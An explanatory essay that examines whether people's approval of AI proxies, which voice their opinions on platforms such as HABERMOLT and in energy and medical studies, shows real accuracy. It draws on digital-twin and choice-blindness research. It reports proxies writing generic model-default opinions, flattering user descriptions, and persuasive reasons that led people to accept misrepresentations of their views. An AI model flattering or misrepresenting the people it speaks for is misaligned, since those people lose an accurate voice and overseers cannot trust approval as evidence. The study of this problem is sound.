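HABERMOLT gives people most of those powers. A proxy interviews its user and keeps what it learns in a text file. On a schedule the user sets, it looks through the open discussions, joins those where it judges that it has enough information, and writes a short opinion in the user's name. When Low and colleagues wrote their report, the platform had 159 proxies, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions. Users may not know about most of the discussions their proxies have joined.

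At any time, a user can edit an opinion, ask the proxy to rewrite it, or withdraw it. They can also edit the memory, the proxy's ranking of other statements and any statement it wrote for the group. The platform recalculates the group's result immediately. Saying no therefore has more effect than it did for Ruth, who didn't know whether refusing would reopen the bargain.

To give users a reason to come back, the platform sends each of them a weekly email about one thing their proxy has done. A language model compares each unreviewed action with the proxy's memory, and the one most likely to misrepresent the user goes at the top of the email, with a link to the page where they can change it. This is a sensible use of the user's limited attention, but the memory itself may be wrong. Low and Duys give the example of a parent interviewed about a proposed social media ban for children under 15.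 The parent leans towards a ban if asked how worried they are about children's mental health, but against it if asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. Whichever question was asked, the proxy's opinion would match the resulting memory, so the comparison would give no reason to flag it in the email.

Very few HABERMOLT users used their right to correct their proxies' opinions. Of the 91 users whose proxies had submitted at least one opinion, 8 had ever revised one. Of the opinions themselves, 82% had never changed. The remaining 18% is surprisingly high if only eight people revised anything. A few keen users may account for most of the changes, or the count may include changes the proxies made themselves, since a proxy can update its earlier opinions during scheduled runs.

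Low and colleagues looked at 12 exchanges in which users told their proxy what was wrong with an opinion. About half followed an email about actions the researchers had flagged as risky, so these visits were not typical. Many users wanted to weaken a claim. One changed a description of AI from "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure". Others wanted to add a position the proxy had left out, such as support for open-source models alongside proprietary ones. One user complained, "I don't even know what this is saying."

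The platform's instructions may have caused some of these problems. They require the proxy to open with a clear claim, avoid phrases such as "however" and not present both sides. Low and colleagues wrote them this way to get a person's actual position instead of a balanced summary. Several users then put the qualifications back. If those users had been asked only whether they endorsed the opinion, some might well have said yes, because it was broadly right and merely overstated.

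Correcting a proxy can also fail. In 3 of the 12 exchanges, the user objected, read the proxy's new version and left without saving it. One of these users had pointed to the failure of central planning in the Soviet Union. The new version acknowledged this failure but kept the conclusion in favour of world government. Unless such users withdraw the original opinion, it stays on the platform unchanged. A count of saved revisions would not distinguish them from people who never had a complaint.

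Even when a user saves a correction, the platform can't distinguish a proxy's mistake from the user's change of mind. If Ruth's proxy misunderstood her views on parking, every opinion it based on that misunderstanding was wrong when it was written, and she would want them all fixed. If she has since sold her car and changed her mind, the earlier opinions were accurate at the time. Only the first kind of correction should count against the proxy. In both cases, HABERMOLT currently applies a correction to future opinions and leaves the user to find and change the old ones by hand, which takes more work the more active the proxy has been.

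### What silence is worth

Some of the other 83 users were probably satisfied, but a user who never opened the email produces the same record as one who read every opinion and agreed with it. The opinions themselves also give some reason to doubt that all 83 were satisfied.

Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where 1 is the most similar. Opinions that proxies wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions from memory began with the phrase "Technical safety governance is". Proxies with longer memories didn't produce more distinctive opinions. These results don't prove that the proxies misrepresented their users, because people can agree with each other and only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. Hardly anybody objected, but the results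 suggest that many proxies wrote what the model would have said for anyone.

We can measure how strong Ruth's silence is as evidence, as we did for her yes. Again, 60 of 100 statements match her view. If she opens only one in ten, corrects 80% of the mismatches she sees and leaves accurate statements alone, she will correct about 3 of the 40 mismatches. Of the 97 statements she has not changed, 60 are matches, so her silence raises the probability of a match from 60% to 62%. If she read everything, only 8 mismatches would remain, and her silence would raise the probability to 88%.

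Ruth reads with the same attention in both cases but reads different amounts, and a platform could record how much she reads. HABERMOLT could separate the opinions that a user opened and left alone from those they never saw. It also lets users approve an action outright, which at least shows that someone visited the page. Agency law sometimes treats a principal's silence as approval of what an agent did, but that settles whether the principal is bound, and people can be bound by agreements they never read.

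Whether people check their proxy depends heavily on what is at stake. Low and Duys at first treated revision as an afterthought but came to see it as the most important part of the platform. They found that getting people to return was at least as hard as representing them accurately or combining their views. Their explanation is that nobody bothers to check a proxy when the discussion won't change anything. Ruth has more reason to check than most HABERMOLT users, because she could lose her parking space. If the council then gave her proxy fifty smaller decisions a year, she would probably stop reading the emails, and her silence would be much weaker evidence of endorsement by the fiftieth decision than it was after the first.

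## Approval and accuracy measured side by side

Nobody could check the silence of HABERMOLT's users against what they thought, because nobody had asked them separately. Fell collected both kinds of evidence from a small group in the United Kingdom. Each person gave a verdict on their own agent, and the person and the agent independently answered the same new questions.

### Twelve people and their energy agents

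Fell selected 12 people through Prolific who varied in age, home technology and how much they used AI. Each filled in a survey about their values, personality, attitudes, household and home. GPT-5, running inside Microsoft Copilot, turned each person's answers into a several-paragraph description that addressed them as "you". The agent was the same model working from that description.

Participants then went through the description in an hour-long video interview and corrected it, mostly by adding things. One said she would rather be cold and have beautiful windows. Participants next talked through three made-up energy scenarios and read their agent's answers. If the two answers were far apart, the participant's spoken comments went into the description and the agent answered again. Sometimes a small edit was enough, but the agents' answers kept supporting a social tariff (a cheaper energy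 rate for people who struggle with their bills) until the description stated outright that the participant preferred other kinds of help.

In the last step, participants took another survey with new scenarios, such as whether a company should be able to slow electric car charging when renewable power is scarce. Their agents answered the same held-out questions separately. Participants were also asked whether their agent represented their preferences well. Ten strongly agreed, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed.

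The held-out answers were much more mixed. How often a person and their agent took the same side ranged from every time to almost never. Most disagreements were moderate, and there was only one case of a strong yes against a strong no.

The agents' errors also had a pattern. Agents never chose "neither", although people sometimes did. They were also more likely than people to support or oppose something strongly rather than somewhat. Whenever an agent and the person it represented took opposite sides on car charging, the agent supported the proposal and the person opposed it. People worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents wrote about the benefits to the grid. The interviews had not covered cars, so the agents had no specific information to use. On one question that required a number, people's answers varied widely, while the agents' were close to the middle of the scale.

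Agents did best on the questions where the participants agreed with one another. Fell argues that the description hardly mattered on those questions, because the model would have given the popular answer anyway. If so, many of the matches are weak evidence of how well the interview captured any individual participant.

### Why ten people strongly agreed

Participants rated their agents without having seen the held-out comparison. They had seen three scenarios, and where the agent got one badly wrong, they had watched it improve. Nearly everyone therefore left the interview having seen their agent end up agreeing with them. "Strongly agree" may have been a fair summary of what they had been shown, so psychological bias isn't needed to explain the ratings. But a correction on one question may not carry over to the next. One participant opposed social tariffs in the interview, and the agent's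 description was changed to match. In the later survey, the agent opposed a proposal that involved such a tariff, but the participant was neutral.

Fell also suggests that people wanted their agents to succeed because they had helped to make them, which psychologists call the IKEA effect. Consistent with this, participants were visibly pleased when an agent matched them and disappointed when it didn't. But every participant helped to build their agent, so there is no group with ready-made agents to compare them with, and the size of the effect is unknown.

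The descriptions were also flattering. One read, "you strongly identify with helping others and being humble and modest". Participants often toned such lines down. One wasn't sure that she was calm and emotionally stable, and another said they were only moderately open to new experience. Evidently, people can resist a compliment when it is stated as a plain claim about their character.

People may find an agent's answer harder to resist when it gives a reason. One participant wanted social tariffs to cost more at busy times of day, partly because this might discourage people from sitting in front of the television all day. The agent's answer focused on how hard it would be for some households to shift their electricity use. The participant thought about this, agreed that it would make things a lot harder, and said the agent "has actually very, very cleverly captured everything that I would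 want".

The agent had not captured what the participant had just said. Fell interprets the agent as having described the person this participant would like to be, or would like others to see, and thinks the participant was glad to accept the description. On the considered-view standard, the agent could also be said to have reached the participant's better judgement before the participant did. But nothing in the exchange shows that the agent inferred this from what it knew about the participant, and a model that expresses concern for struggling households no matter whom it represents would have written the same thing.

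### A personality sketch that fits everyone

Fell's remaining possible explanation, the Barnum effect, goes back to a classroom experiment in the 1940s. The psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a questionnaire called the Diagnostic Interest Blank and later handed them all the same personality sketch. One typical line said that the reader was sociable at some times and reserved at others. *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) gives the number of students as 39. They rated the sketch from 0 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), and the average was 4.26, according to the Human Truth Foundation. Teaching slides from the University of Western Ontario trace the sentences to a newsstand astrology book and report that repeats of the experiment in the 1970s and 1980s averaged 4.2.

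The students may have been right about themselves. Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, compares such statements to the observation that an animal has two eyes, which is true of every vertebrate and so useless for telling one from another. The fallacy in his title is to infer from "this describes me" that the test behind the description works. A designer using retrospective endorsement makes the same inference when treating the principal's approval as proof that the proxy has understood the principal.

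People's ratings of a text can depend on whether they think it is about them. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) cites research in which people rated a supposedly personal description above a general one, although the wording was the same. In the paper's own experiment, which used fictitious predictions, people found the positive ones more valid and more personal. Fell's participants had good reason to think the text was about them, since they had supplied the facts and watched them being entered.

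Fell's agents justified their answers by citing choice, transparency and "core values", while the people themselves mentioned a relative or a television programme. He attributes this partly to training, which rewards models for sounding balanced and reasonable. Few people oppose transparency, so few will object to an agent that favours it on their behalf.

Forer's sketch committed nobody to a decision, but a proxy's general reasons can accompany a specific one. One of Fell's participants opposed a proposal because it lacked fail-safes and might leave a sick child in the cold. The agent supported it, adding that it would want strong transparency and safeguards. Because both were concerned about safeguards, the agent's reasoning could have looked like a good match if the participant had read it without the decision.

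Vagueness can also raise approval. Dickson and Kelly report that clients praised clinicians more for vague, general interpretations than for accurate, specific ones, which may teach clinicians to be vague. A developer who adjusts proxies to raise their approval ratings could likewise make them vaguer.

Fell doesn't establish that the Barnum effect was at work. He never showed participants somebody else's agent, so we don't know whether they would have liked it just as much. Some of their comments are evidence against the effect. One participant could apparently tell a particular detail from a general one, since she called her description "somewhat generic" but was pleased when her agent brought up her need for the cooker, which she had mentioned herself.

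### When the person's own answer is unsteady

Fell limits what he concludes from the gap between approval and accuracy. He presents his counts as illustrations, because twelve people are too few to estimate how common any of this is. He also doubts that the survey answers can serve as the truth against which to mark the agents. People answer the same question differently from one week to the next, and few of his participants had thought about car charging before he asked, so an agent that missed someone's answer one day might have matched it a few days later. He therefore doesn't claim that "real" accuracy was low while approval was high. He makes a firmer claim about the pattern in the agents' answers, because random wavering by the participants would not make the agents so decisive and so alike.

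One way to reduce the problem is to record the person's answer moments before showing them the agent's. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, did this with 15 people who were training an agent to make medical decisions for them in case they lost the capacity to decide. Each person read five scenarios about serious illness and chose whether they would want to be resuscitated. After choosing, they saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons, and said whether they agreed. The agent based its recommendations on the person's stated values and their feedback on the previous round.

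Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 decisions (87%), but in nine of those 65 the agent had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen. The published decisions can be sorted the same way as Ruth's imaginary ones.

| | Person agreed | Person disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent matched the person's own choice | 56 | 0 | 56 |
| Agent recommended the opposite | 9 | 10 | 19 |
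| Total | 65 | 10 | 75 |

The agent matched the person's prior answer 75% of the time, but people accepted its recommendation 87% of the time. They accepted 9 of the 19 recommendations that didn't match, a false acceptance rate of 47%. An accepted recommendation therefore had an 86% chance of being a match, compared with 75% for all recommendations, and every recommendation they rejected was a mismatch. The false acceptance rate is lower than the 70% in Ruth's example, but the question here was stark, and participants had written down their own choice a minute earlier. Someone asked about six storeys and a setback, with no prior answer to look back on, could easily be more accepting.

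The 47% comes from 19 decisions by a handful of people, so the true rate could be well above or below it. Some of the nine acceptances may also have been honest changes of mind, since Sim and colleagues think the agent's reasoning influenced people.

### Accuracy against a person's own consistency

Neither experiment measured how often people would have contradicted themselves without an agent involved, but larger studies of digital twins have. A digital twin is a language model that is given extensive information about a real person and is meant to answer questions as that person would. Researchers test it on held-out questions, without asking the person to approve its answers.

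*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early example. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and the researchers gave each person's agent the full transcript. People and agents then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of attitudes, and the people answered them again two weeks later. The agents matched 68.85% of the people's answers, and the people matched 81.25% of their own. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, which the researchers call normalised accuracy. A score of 1 would mean the agent predicts a person's answers as well as the person repeats them.

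This correction is sensible because an agent can't be expected to match an answer that the person wouldn't repeat. But random guessing would match 27% of the answers and score 0.33, and agents that knew only a person's age, race, gender and political ideology scored 0.71. A score of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean the agent has captured 85% of the person. Two hours of interview closed about half the gap between the demographic agents' score and the person's own consistency.

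The ratio also doesn't show which answers the proxy missed. Suppose Ruth answers 100 questions and repeats 80 of her answers two weeks later, and her proxy matches 68 of the original 100. The proxy scores 68/80, or 0.85. It may have matched 68 of the 80 answers she repeated, or only 48 of those and all 20 that she changed. The difference would matter a good deal to Ruth, since the answers she repeated are the ones she is likely to defend in a meeting.

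Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built a public collection of this kind by asking 2,058 Americans 500 questions, which took each person almost two and a half hours. They measured accuracy on numerical questions by how far an answer was from the person's original one. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that is off by one point is wrong by a sixth of the range and scores 0.83. By this measure, people repeated their own answers with 82% accuracy, and the twins reached 72%, or 88% of the human figure.

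That result looked less encouraging after most of the same team compared the twins with simpler alternatives. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited people from the same group to take part in 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes ranging from job applications to sharing news articles. They scored the full twins against personas given only 14 demographic facts, the model with no information about anyone, and random answers.

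| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model 500 answers made it no more accurate than giving it 14 demographic facts, since the difference of 0.002 could easily be chance. Random answers scored 0.629, so a figure such as 75% is much less impressive than it sounds. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tests models on personality questionnaires, likewise warns that a low average error is not in itself evidence of individualised behaviour.

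The full twins did do better on correlation, which measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that do so too. Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose four neighbours would accept buildings of 2, 4, 6 and 8 storeys. A generic proxy that answers 5 for all of them is wrong by 3, 1, 1 and 3, or 2 on average. Personal proxies that answer 4, 6, 8 and 10 are also wrong by 2 on average, but they rank the neighbours correctly, for a correlation of 1, while the generic proxy can't rank them at all. A council that wants to know who minds tall buildings most should prefer the personal proxies, but they are worse for the neighbour who would accept 4 storeys, because her error rises from one storey to two.

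In practice the order was far from perfect. Peng and colleagues liken a correlation of 0.2 to the one between height and intelligence. Some of the shortfall may be unavoidable, because five hundred answers about other things may not help much in predicting the next one. They also trained a conventional statistical model on the same background information plus up to 650 people's real answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29.

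The correlation was even lower on political questions and on questions with a socially desirable answer, which the twins tended to give. Their answers expressed more trust than those of the people they modelled, and more willingness to pay tax for other people's healthcare. Fell's agent, which expressed concern for households that can't shift their electricity use, fits this pattern.

Later work suggests that richer information can overcome some of the sameness. Park and colleagues have since rewritten their paper around a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and compared each simulated person with a generic simulation that had no information about anyone. Simulations built from demographic facts agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the real person only 61%. Simulations built from both the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the real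 person 73%, close to the 80% at which people agreed with themselves. Given this improvement, we should be wary of treating the results for Fell's agents as permanent. Some of the improvement may come from the choice of questions, since survey answers are a good guide to other survey answers. Peng and colleagues tested their twins on unfamiliar material.

The interview may not need to be very long. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. That is encouraging for a council with ten minutes per resident, although random fragments of a two-hour conversation probably cover more subjects than one short conversation would.

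The rewritten paper's results are less reassuring about bargaining. Participants also played five games in which they decided how to share money or whether to cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' predictions of people's choices were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for predicting the group's average for everybody. Richer information didn't help. The researchers attribute this to simulations acting too much like the rational player of economic theory. If the same holds for proxies, one that states Ruth's opinions well may still predict poorly which trade-offs she would accept.

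### What one principal can see

Ruth sees only her own proxy's answer. If it is moderate, reasonable and in favour of slower car charging, she can compare it only with her own view, so she can't tell whether the model based it on her interview or would have written it for anybody. Only someone who reads many proxies' answers together could notice that they are all in favour, just as readers had to look at a whole discussion on HABERMOLT to see how many opinions opened with the same words.

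Suppose 100 households have agents, and 60 support slower charging while 40 oppose it. Every agent supports it. The 60 supporters approve of their agents' answer because they agree with it. If the 40 opponents accept the wrong answer as often as the people in the resuscitation study did, 19 of them approve too. The approval rate is then 79%, even though the agents took no account of anyone's views. The other 21 opponents complain, and each complaint appears to concern a single faulty agent. Even if the company corrects all 21 agents, it will record only 21 of the 40 households as opposed.

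More testing by each household wouldn't reveal the pattern either. A supporter of slower charging could check a dozen similar proposals and find the agent right every time, because the model's default matches the supporter's own view. People whose views are furthest from the default are best placed to notice a problem. Peng and colleagues found that twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes, or political views away from the centre, so complaints would come disproportionately from them. Most of Fell's participants were content to give general consent to future uses of their agents and opt out of any they disliked.

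## Whether people notice that the words are not theirs

People can opt out of a wrong answer only if they notice that it is wrong. For twenty years, psychologists have studied a harsher version of this problem by secretly replacing people's answers and seeing whether they object. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues published the first of these experiments in 2005. They showed people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in 3 of the 15 rounds used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

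According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people missed 87% of the swaps as they happened, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment. Some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. This original form of choice blindness involves a preference between two strangers' faces, which is weaker than Ruth's wish to keep her parking. Later experiments came closer to her case by swapping opinions.

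### Opinions turned round

For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated broad principles, and the others rated statements on current disputes, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale. The original statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. Their ratings stayed where they were, so someone who had wanted to forbid surveillance now appeared to want it permitted.

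Participants read three of their answers aloud, two of them reversed, and explained each one. They detected 47% of the reversals, counting a few where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Most who objected assumed they had misread the question. 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued unmistakably for the opposite of their own view. People with strong opinions missed fewer reversals, but they still missed 31% when their rating was at the very end of the scale. The researchers told participants about the reversals straight away, so the experiment can't show whether any of the new opinions would have lasted.

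The same group used a similar trick near the end of Sweden's 2010 general election campaign. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) asked 162 people which of the two coalitions they meant to vote for, then asked them 12 questions on which the coalitions disagreed. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in a second sheet with answers favouring the other coalition and stuck it over the original. The false sheet changed nearly seven answers on average. Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain.

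The experimenter then added up the sheet with each participant, and 92% accepted a total that put them in the opposite political camp. This is understandable, because they had already let most of the individual answers pass and could see that the sum was correct. Ruth could end up in the same position if she reads a transcript one concession at a time and lets each one go. She may then find it hard to disown a plan that plainly follows from them.

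Participants' voting intentions also shifted by 16 points on a 100-point scale towards the false total, compared with 2 points in a control group with unaltered sheets. The researchers' main figure is that 48% were willing to consider changing coalition, but this includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. The trick's effect is clearer in the 10% who switched sides and the 19% who went from a definite choice to none. The researchers did not ask participants again after that session.

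### How long an accepted answer lasts

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked people for their views again after altering some of their answers. They recruited 150 people on a Swedish university campus and analysed data from 140. Participants rated policy statements from 0 to 100 on a tablet, which then showed them four of their answers, including two it had moved to the other side of the midpoint. Half the participants only had to read out each statement and say where they stood, while the other half also had to explain why. Everyone could change an answer by pressing a button, and participants corrected 48% of the altered ones.

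Participants rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later and again about a week later. The researchers told them about the trick only after the last rating. The table gives the share of answers on the opposite side from the person's original answer.

| First answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the person accepted it | 73% | 41% |
| Altered, and the person corrected it | 10% | 10% |
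| Not altered | 11% | 12% |

The gap between 41% and 12% overstates the effect of the swap. People had been less confident of the answers they let pass (56 out of 100) than of those they corrected (70), and less confident opinions may drift more anyway. But drift can't explain the whole gap. The tablet chose at random which answers to alter, so people would have let about half of the unaltered answers pass had those been altered too. Even if all the drift had occurred in that half, only about 23% of those answers would have changed sides, compared with 41%.

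If we compare all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones, whether or not people noticed, the alteration moved opinions by about 13 points after a few minutes and 5 points after a week. Strandberg and colleagues report that a second experiment with 232 people replicated the findings. In that experiment, people who did better on a short test of analytical thinking corrected more alterations, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

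Explaining an accepted answer made its effect larger. Among people who only acknowledged their answers, those who accepted an altered one moved about 17 points further than those who corrected one. The difference was about 26 points among people who also gave reasons. The experimenter offered no arguments, so these participants had in effect persuaded themselves.

Adding the question "Why do you endorse this plan?" to the council's form could therefore do harm as well as good. It might make Ruth read more carefully. In the experiment, people who had to explain themselves corrected 53% of the alterations, compared with 44% for those who didn't, though the difference could be chance. But if Ruth overlooks an error and then writes a paragraph defending it, she may come to believe it. A follow-up survey a week later would then seem to confirm that her proxy had been right.

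Other studies have not always found lasting effects. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) tested preferences for faces. According to Strandberg and colleagues, they found a change at first but none a week later. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) altered people's answers to political statements in Argentina and found no change in how those people meant to vote.

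People's failure to notice swapped answers has proved easier to reproduce than the change of mind. *How to change the opinion on opinion change*, a project report from the Swedish group published by the research foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, describes this failure, called choice blindness, as very prevalent in every cultural context the group tested. Some critics think people accept swaps only because their first answers were close to random. The group replies that the altered opinions persist. That suggests the later answers weren't random, but it doesn't show that people held the earlier ones firmly. Someone with no real view on a policy could easily pick one up from a false survey answer and keep it for a week.

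### Choosing between two AI responses

The experiment closest to language models tested people's judgements about which of two responses is better, not their own opinions. Developers train language models partly on such judgements. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people on Prolific make 20 judgements each. For 10 of the 20, a new page then showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected.

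People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, leaving 91% undetected (95% interval 86.2% to 94.2%). The true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater, because the interval is calculated as if the swaps were independent, but each person supplied four of them. All 18 objections came from 11 of the 50 people.

Wu used language models, with a manual check, to work out which response each justification was about. In 21% of the swaps, people gave reasons that fitted only the swapped response, so the 91% figure does not mean that people adopted it that often. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, and then praised the rejected response for its "specific and accurate information" about how bright the object was. In 34.5% of the swaps, the reasons fitted the response the person had originally chosen, and in another 35.5% they were too vague to trace to either, as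 in "Good response. I like it".

Wu takes the 34.5% as a sign that people remembered their original choice without realising that the page had changed. A simpler explanation is that some of them may have barely read the page because they thought they knew what was on it, and wrote down the reasons they already had in mind. Ruth could do the same with her transcript. If she remembers her interview well and assumes that the proxy followed it, she can endorse what she told the interviewer without finding out what the proxy said.

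In a questionnaire after the task, nine people who had never objected to a swap could still describe what had happened. They may have noticed at the time and said nothing, or the questions may have helped them work it out afterwards.

### Noticing and saying nothing

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues argue in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) that people often notice a switch without saying so, and that earlier researchers mistook much of this silent noticing for blindness. In the first of their two experiments, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs, then looked at one photograph for five seconds and explained why they had picked it. In eight rounds it was the one they had not chosen, and participants objected 56% of the time.

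The researchers then revealed the trick, gave participants a sheet showing every pair, and asked them to mark the pairs that had been swapped. Participants correctly marked 115 of the 138 swaps they had not clearly objected to. Of the ten people who had never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the wrong photograph. Many of the people who had objected only some of the time had thought that they had pressed the wrong key or that the computer had made an error.

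The second experiment used black-and-white faces, as in 2005, and its results were much less clear. Its 23 participants later marked only 20 of the 68 swaps they hadn't reported. Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments to estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of all unreported swaps, but the rate was 83% for the photographs and 29% for the faces. The sheet is also an imperfect test of noticing. Some correct marks were probably lucky guesses, since people also marked a fair number of unswapped faces. But they marked only about half of the face swaps they had objected to out loud, so they must have forgotten many that they had noticed.

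Participants' pupils widened more at swapped pictures than at correct ones, whether or not the participants objected. Grassi and colleagues interpret this as surprise. Similarly, in Rieznik and colleagues' political survey, people were less confident about altered answers even when they didn't detect the alteration. Both results suggest that a swap can register with people who don't object, though neither proves that they knew what had happened.

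Hall and colleagues had anticipated the objection that people noticed the switch but kept quiet. After their moral survey, they asked participants increasingly pointed questions and finally showed them the trick. Few claimed to have noticed anything they hadn't already mentioned, and many seemed surprised. They also point out that anyone embarrassed at having defended an opinion that wasn't theirs had a reason to claim they had noticed. Grassi and colleagues reply that a convincing magic trick can make people doubt their own memory, and that objecting in front of the experimenter feels like making an accusation. They accept that the results of their computer tasks may not fully apply to experiments with sleight of hand.

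Wu considers the dispute irrelevant to training data, because someone who notices an error and says nothing produces the same label as someone who doesn't notice it. The council's spreadsheet would also record a yes for both, but the council would need a different remedy for each. A resident who hasn't noticed an error needs to see her own earlier answer next to the proxy's. One who has noticed and kept quiet needs an easier way to object, and perhaps some assurance that her objection will change something.

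### From a secret swap to an open transcript

Ruth has advantages over the people in these experiments, who had no reason to suspect a trick and believed they were looking at their own answers. She knows that a machine wrote the transcript, and the council has asked her to judge it. Such requests can work, since Fell's participants toned down the compliments in their descriptions when asked to correct them.

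Wu's task also made swaps unusually hard to catch. People read short texts by strangers on subjects they had no stake in, and they couldn't look back at the response they had chosen. Many of their choices were probably close calls, since they agreed with the existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ruth should find her opinion of her own street easier to remember, so it would be wrong to use 91%, or the rate from any other swap experiment, as her false acceptance rate in the earlier calculation.

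But openness doesn't solve the problem by itself. The people in Sim and colleagues' resuscitation study knew they were judging an agent's recommendations, yet their false acceptance rate was 47%, close to the 52% of altered answers that people accepted in Strandberg and colleagues' first experiment. Inviting people to find errors also doesn't help if they don't take up the invitation, and most of HABERMOLT's users didn't.

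Ruth may also receive a long transcript weeks after her interview, whereas Wu's participants saw one short response within a second of choosing. Grassi and colleagues cite research in which people were worse at detecting a swap made days after their choice. If Ruth comes across a concession she doesn't recognise, she may assume that it came from something she told the interviewer and has since forgotten.

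Proxies also tend to make subtler errors than a reversal. Ruth would probably be alarmed if a proxy said she wanted no cheap flats at all, but she might not be if it described her figure of half the flats as "a preference" when she had meant it as a condition. Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, tested a milder alteration by giving people false feedback that made them look more open to rival candidates than their own answers had. The participants came to see themselves as more open, at least for the moment.

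Smaller changes may not be harder to notice. In the Swedish election study, the answers that people corrected had moved no further along the scale than the ones they let pass. But all of those answers had crossed from one side to the other, so the comparison doesn't cover a proxy that keeps a person on the correct side but overstates or understates their view. In Grassi and colleagues' experiment with faces, people were less likely to report a swap when the two faces were about equally attractive, but similarity made no clear difference with the colour photographs.

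The evidence is also mixed on whether people are more likely to notice errors about things that matter to them. Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of the swaps. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that making the choice more relevant to the participants did not change the effect. In the election study, people who described themselves as politically engaged corrected no more answers than anyone else.

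People's confidence in the particular answer is a better guide to whether they will notice a change. Strandberg and colleagues found that people were most likely to correct an altered answer when their original view was both extreme and confidently held. Ruth is therefore likely to catch a false statement about her parking, but less likely to catch one about how far the top floors should be set back, because she had no firm opinion to compare it with. Her proxy is also more likely to be wrong about the setback, since her interview contained nothing about what she thought of it.

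## Whether the proxy's words change the view being asked about

Because Ruth has no firm opinion about the setback, she could also more easily pick one up from the transcript. She could read every line, notice everything her proxy conceded and sincerely endorse a view she didn't hold beforehand. Swapping people's answers can shift their opinions even when nobody argues for the new answers, and a proxy's transcript contains many arguments.

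### Reasons, source and position

Reading the transcript could change Ruth's mind because its reasons persuade her, because she defers to the proxy, or because she anchors on the figure of six storeys.

An experimenter can separate these routes by changing one part of the transcript and leaving the rest alone. The table shows how such a change should affect the shift in Ruth's view if only one route caused it.

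| Change to the transcript | Persuasion by reasons | Deference to the source | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the reasons | Shift disappears | Shift stays | Shift stays |
| Credit the text to a source she doesn't trust | Shift stays | Shift disappears | Shift stays |
| Propose seven storeys instead of six, without reasons | No shift | She moves towards seven | She moves towards seven |

Changing the figure can't show whether Ruth is deferring to its source or anchoring on the figure itself, because we would expect her to follow it either way. The experimenter would also have to change the source, ideally to one that nobody would defer to, such as a random number generator.

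Real results are rarely this clear. Ruth may read an argument more charitably because she trusts whoever made it, and a figure given without an argument may prompt her to think of her own reasons for it.

### Random assessments of people's values

In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) asked people in the United States whether a donor kidney should go to a patient who would live longer after the transplant or to one who had more children to support. Participants also read an assessment of their own values, supposedly by an AI system, which said, without giving reasons, that they cared about life expectancy or that they cared about dependents. The researchers had assigned the assessments at random.

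In Study 1, 91 people judged ten pairs, read their assessment, and then judged the same pairs again in a different order. The assessment had no detectable effect on their choices.

In Study 2, the 322 participants read the assessment before making any decisions about kidneys. They first rated 14 statements about other considerations, such as race, so that the AI system's verdict would seem to have some basis. People who read that they cared more about life expectancy chose the longer-lived patient 56% of the time, compared with 45% in a control group that received no assessment (p = 0.056). The test was one-sided, checking only for a shift in the predicted direction, so the evidence is weaker than that figure might suggest. People who read that they cared more about dependents chose the longer-lived patient 40% of the time, not clearly different from the control group.

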